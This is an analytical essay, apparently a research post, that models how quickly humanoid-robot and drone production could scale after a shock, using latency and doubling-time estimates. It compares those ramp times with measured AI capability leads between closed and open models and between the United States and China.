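The range of 1.4 to 2.2 fits four of the six cases. Rubber is far above it, partly because an industry that hardly exists can multiply its output very quickly. Drones are below it, but that row seems to measure the wrong thing. It counts FPV drones made anywhere in the world, including hobby models, and the war gave hobby makers no reason to expand. Ukraine's output at least doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which would make drones one of the stronger cases.

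A drawback of dividing the two multipliers is that the result depends on when the shock began, which is unclear in the American cases. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold before the shock, probably because the government had started to rearm. If some of the "before" years were already part of the expansion, the ratio of 1.7 understates how much growth sped up.

Denain and Rivière then multiply the present growth rate of each kind of robot by 1.4 to 2.2. This gives the biggest increases to products that are already growing fastest, but the six cases don't show that pattern. Rubber was barely growing before its shock and ended up growing fastest. The growth rate after a shock is more useful for estimating a ramp than the ratio of growth after the shock to growth before it. The six doubling times run from 5 to 30 months, and half are about 8 months or less.

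### An estimate of total time

As a formula, the total time for a ramp is

T = L + d × log₂(Q₁/Q₀)

L is the latency, d is the doubling time, Q₀ is the starting yearly output and Q₁ is the target yearly output. The totals below are original calculations from this formula using assumed inputs, not a published forecast.

Suppose an actor starts with 200,000 humanoids a year, which is Denain and Rivière's figure for world output at the end of 2027, and wants a million a year. That is a fivefold rise, or 2.32 doublings. With a latency of 9 months, as in China, and a doubling time of 8 months, as for American fighters, the total is

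9 + (8 × 2.32) = 27.6 months

| Assumptions | Latency | Doubling time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant in China | 9 months | 8 months | 28 months |
| Refitted Western car plant | 12 months | 8 months | 31 months |
| New plant in the West | 24 months | 8 months | 43 months |
| China, with AI halving both times | 4.5 months | 4 months | 14 months |

The last row is an optimistic estimate for AI. Its four-month doubling time is shorter than any in the six historical cases, and Tesla took almost twice the row's 4.5 months to get from groundbreaking to trial cars. Halving the waiting time as well as the thinking time would require, at every step of the ramp, a shortcut like the one xAI found with its generators.

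The first row looks reasonable beside Denain and Rivière's forecast. If the shock came at the end of 2027, output would reach about 2.1 million a year by the end of 2030, within the 1.5 to 3 million they consider clearly achievable. An 8-month doubling time is faster than the roughly yearly doubling that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates for a whole automated economy, but production of a single product can grow faster by drawing machines and people away from others.

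Parts supply should not rule out the target. Existing expansion plans would roughly double reducer output by 2028, and the doubled output would be about enough for a million humanoids a year if no other robots used reducers.

The formula also assumes that output stays flat until the first new plant opens. If existing makers kept doubling output every nine months during that wait, as Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, output would be 400,000 when the plant opened, and the total time would fall to about 20 months. Doubling at that rate would require spare capacity at those makers and their suppliers, which a sudden shock might use up quickly.

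#### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, across a range that the cases support, gives these totals:

| Input changed | From | To | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 6 months | 24 months | 25 to 43 months |
| Doubling time | 5.5 months | 16 months | 22 to 46 months |
| Starting output | 500,000 a year | 64,000 a year | 17 to 41 months |
| Target | 400,000 a year | 10 million a year | 17 to 54 months |

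For an actor in China, the doubling time matters more than the latency. Halving the doubling time would save about 9 months, while halving the latency would save 4.5. For a new plant in the West, the latency matters more because it lasts 24 months, longer than the growth that follows. Halving it would save 12 months.

Starting output matters as much as either of them. The lowest figure, 64,000 a year, is the rate at which manufacturers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Starting at that rate instead of 200,000 a year would add about 13 months.

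In the 28-month case, factories would have built about 920,000 robots by the time they reached a rate of a million a year, most of them in the final year.

#### A drone-like product

For a small drone that workshops can assemble, assume a latency of 2 months, a start of 2 million drones a year and a target of 10 million, which is again a fivefold rise. With an 8-month doubling time the total is

2 + (8 × 2.32) = 20.6 months

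With a 12-month doubling time, closer to what Ukraine achieved, the total is 30 months, longer than for humanoids in China. Halving the latency would save one month, while halving an 8-month doubling time would save nine. Drone makers therefore have the advantage of an early start and a large base, but they don't necessarily multiply their output faster.

The advantage is clearest over short periods. With the 8-month doubling time, the drone makers would build about 1.4 million drones in the first seven months. They would have built almost 1.2 million of those without any expansion. In the same seven months, the humanoid makers would build about 117,000 robots, none of them in new plants.

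### How long leads in AI last

Researchers usually measure a lead by asking how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best one today. Epoch AI has done this for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. It compared models on an index that combines scores on many tests. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one.

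That figure is at the low end. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score would raise the gap to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months, since Epoch AI says the best score rises by about 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't optimise for, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

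Gaps in particular skills are similar. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open models were 4 to 7 months behind in narrow cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. That test is closer to physical work, but passing it doesn't mean a model can physically assemble furniture.

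Leads among the top laboratories are shorter. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time on top was about seven weeks. A laboratory's lead may last longer than a single model's, because the laboratory can replace its top model with a newer one of its own.

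The AI gap between the United States and China matters most for a contest in hardware. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is probably better, because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that weren't public. DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

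Some later evidence points to a smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests in July. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored only 3% below American ones, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But this estimate doesn't show how many months separate the models, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was reporting that the gap could grow to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months.

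| Lead | Months |
|---|---|
| Closed over open models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 to 7, depending on the method |
| Closed over open models, cyber (AI Security Institute; Epoch AI) | 4 to 7; 6 to 7 |
| United States over China, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| United States over China, spring 2026 (CAISI) | 8 |
| Longest single lead between laboratories since GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | a little over 3 |

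All of these comparisons use publicly available models, so a laboratory's private lead may be longer. The 28-month ramp is still four times as long as a seven-month lead, and the 14-month ramp, which assumes AI halves every delay, is twice as long. A builder with a seven-month lead would lose it two months before its first new Chinese robot plant opened.

### What could change the comparison

An actor could build the machines before the AI exists and install the AI later. To be making a million humanoids a year on the day its AI was ready, it would have to start 28 months earlier, without being sure the AI would arrive on time. Building only the plants early would be cheaper and would save the 9-month latency. But the actor might build the wrong thing. Robots with simple hands might be of little use to an AI that needed dexterous ones, just as Ford's tools for the B-24 didn't fit the B-29.

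**Using what exists.** A rich actor could buy existing machines. The world makes about 9 million drones in seven months, and factories have roughly five million industrial robots. But most of those robots are fixed arms, so better software could make them do more where they are but couldn't move them to another site. Other customers would compete for the drones, though a government could requisition those on its own territory. Taking over plants helps more with products they already make, because AI-directed workers could then raise output without waiting for new plants.

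**Rivals that expand too.** If two actors start from the same base, wait equally long for their first plants and double output every 8 months, a seven-month head start gives the leader 1.8 times the rival's output. That is a useful lead, but a difference in starting base can easily outweigh it. Chinese companies shipped about 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 32 times as many as everyone else combined. At the same doubling time, the rest of the world would need a head start of about 40 months to catch up. Makers with so little output could probably double faster than every 8 months for a while, especially if car companies joined them, but a seven-month lead in AI wouldn't close the gap by itself.

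The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that the American lead may be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. For hardware, though, the important date is when the rival gets AI good enough to run the machines. If that takes seven months, the leader's further progress in the meantime doesn't change that date.

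A widening lead would help the leader build only if the newer AI also shortened the ramp. For example, if the newer AI halved the doubling time once the first Chinese plant opened, the total would fall from 28 months to 18. The leader could also delay the rival. Ahmed names export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Such measures could lengthen the seven months, but the rival might respond by putting more of its money into factories.

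Slowing down would use up the same lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, discusses an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. An actor would need a lead of at least 14 months, on the most favourable assumptions here, to reach production of a million robots a year before a rival could begin. The longest gap that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models since 2023 was also 14 months.
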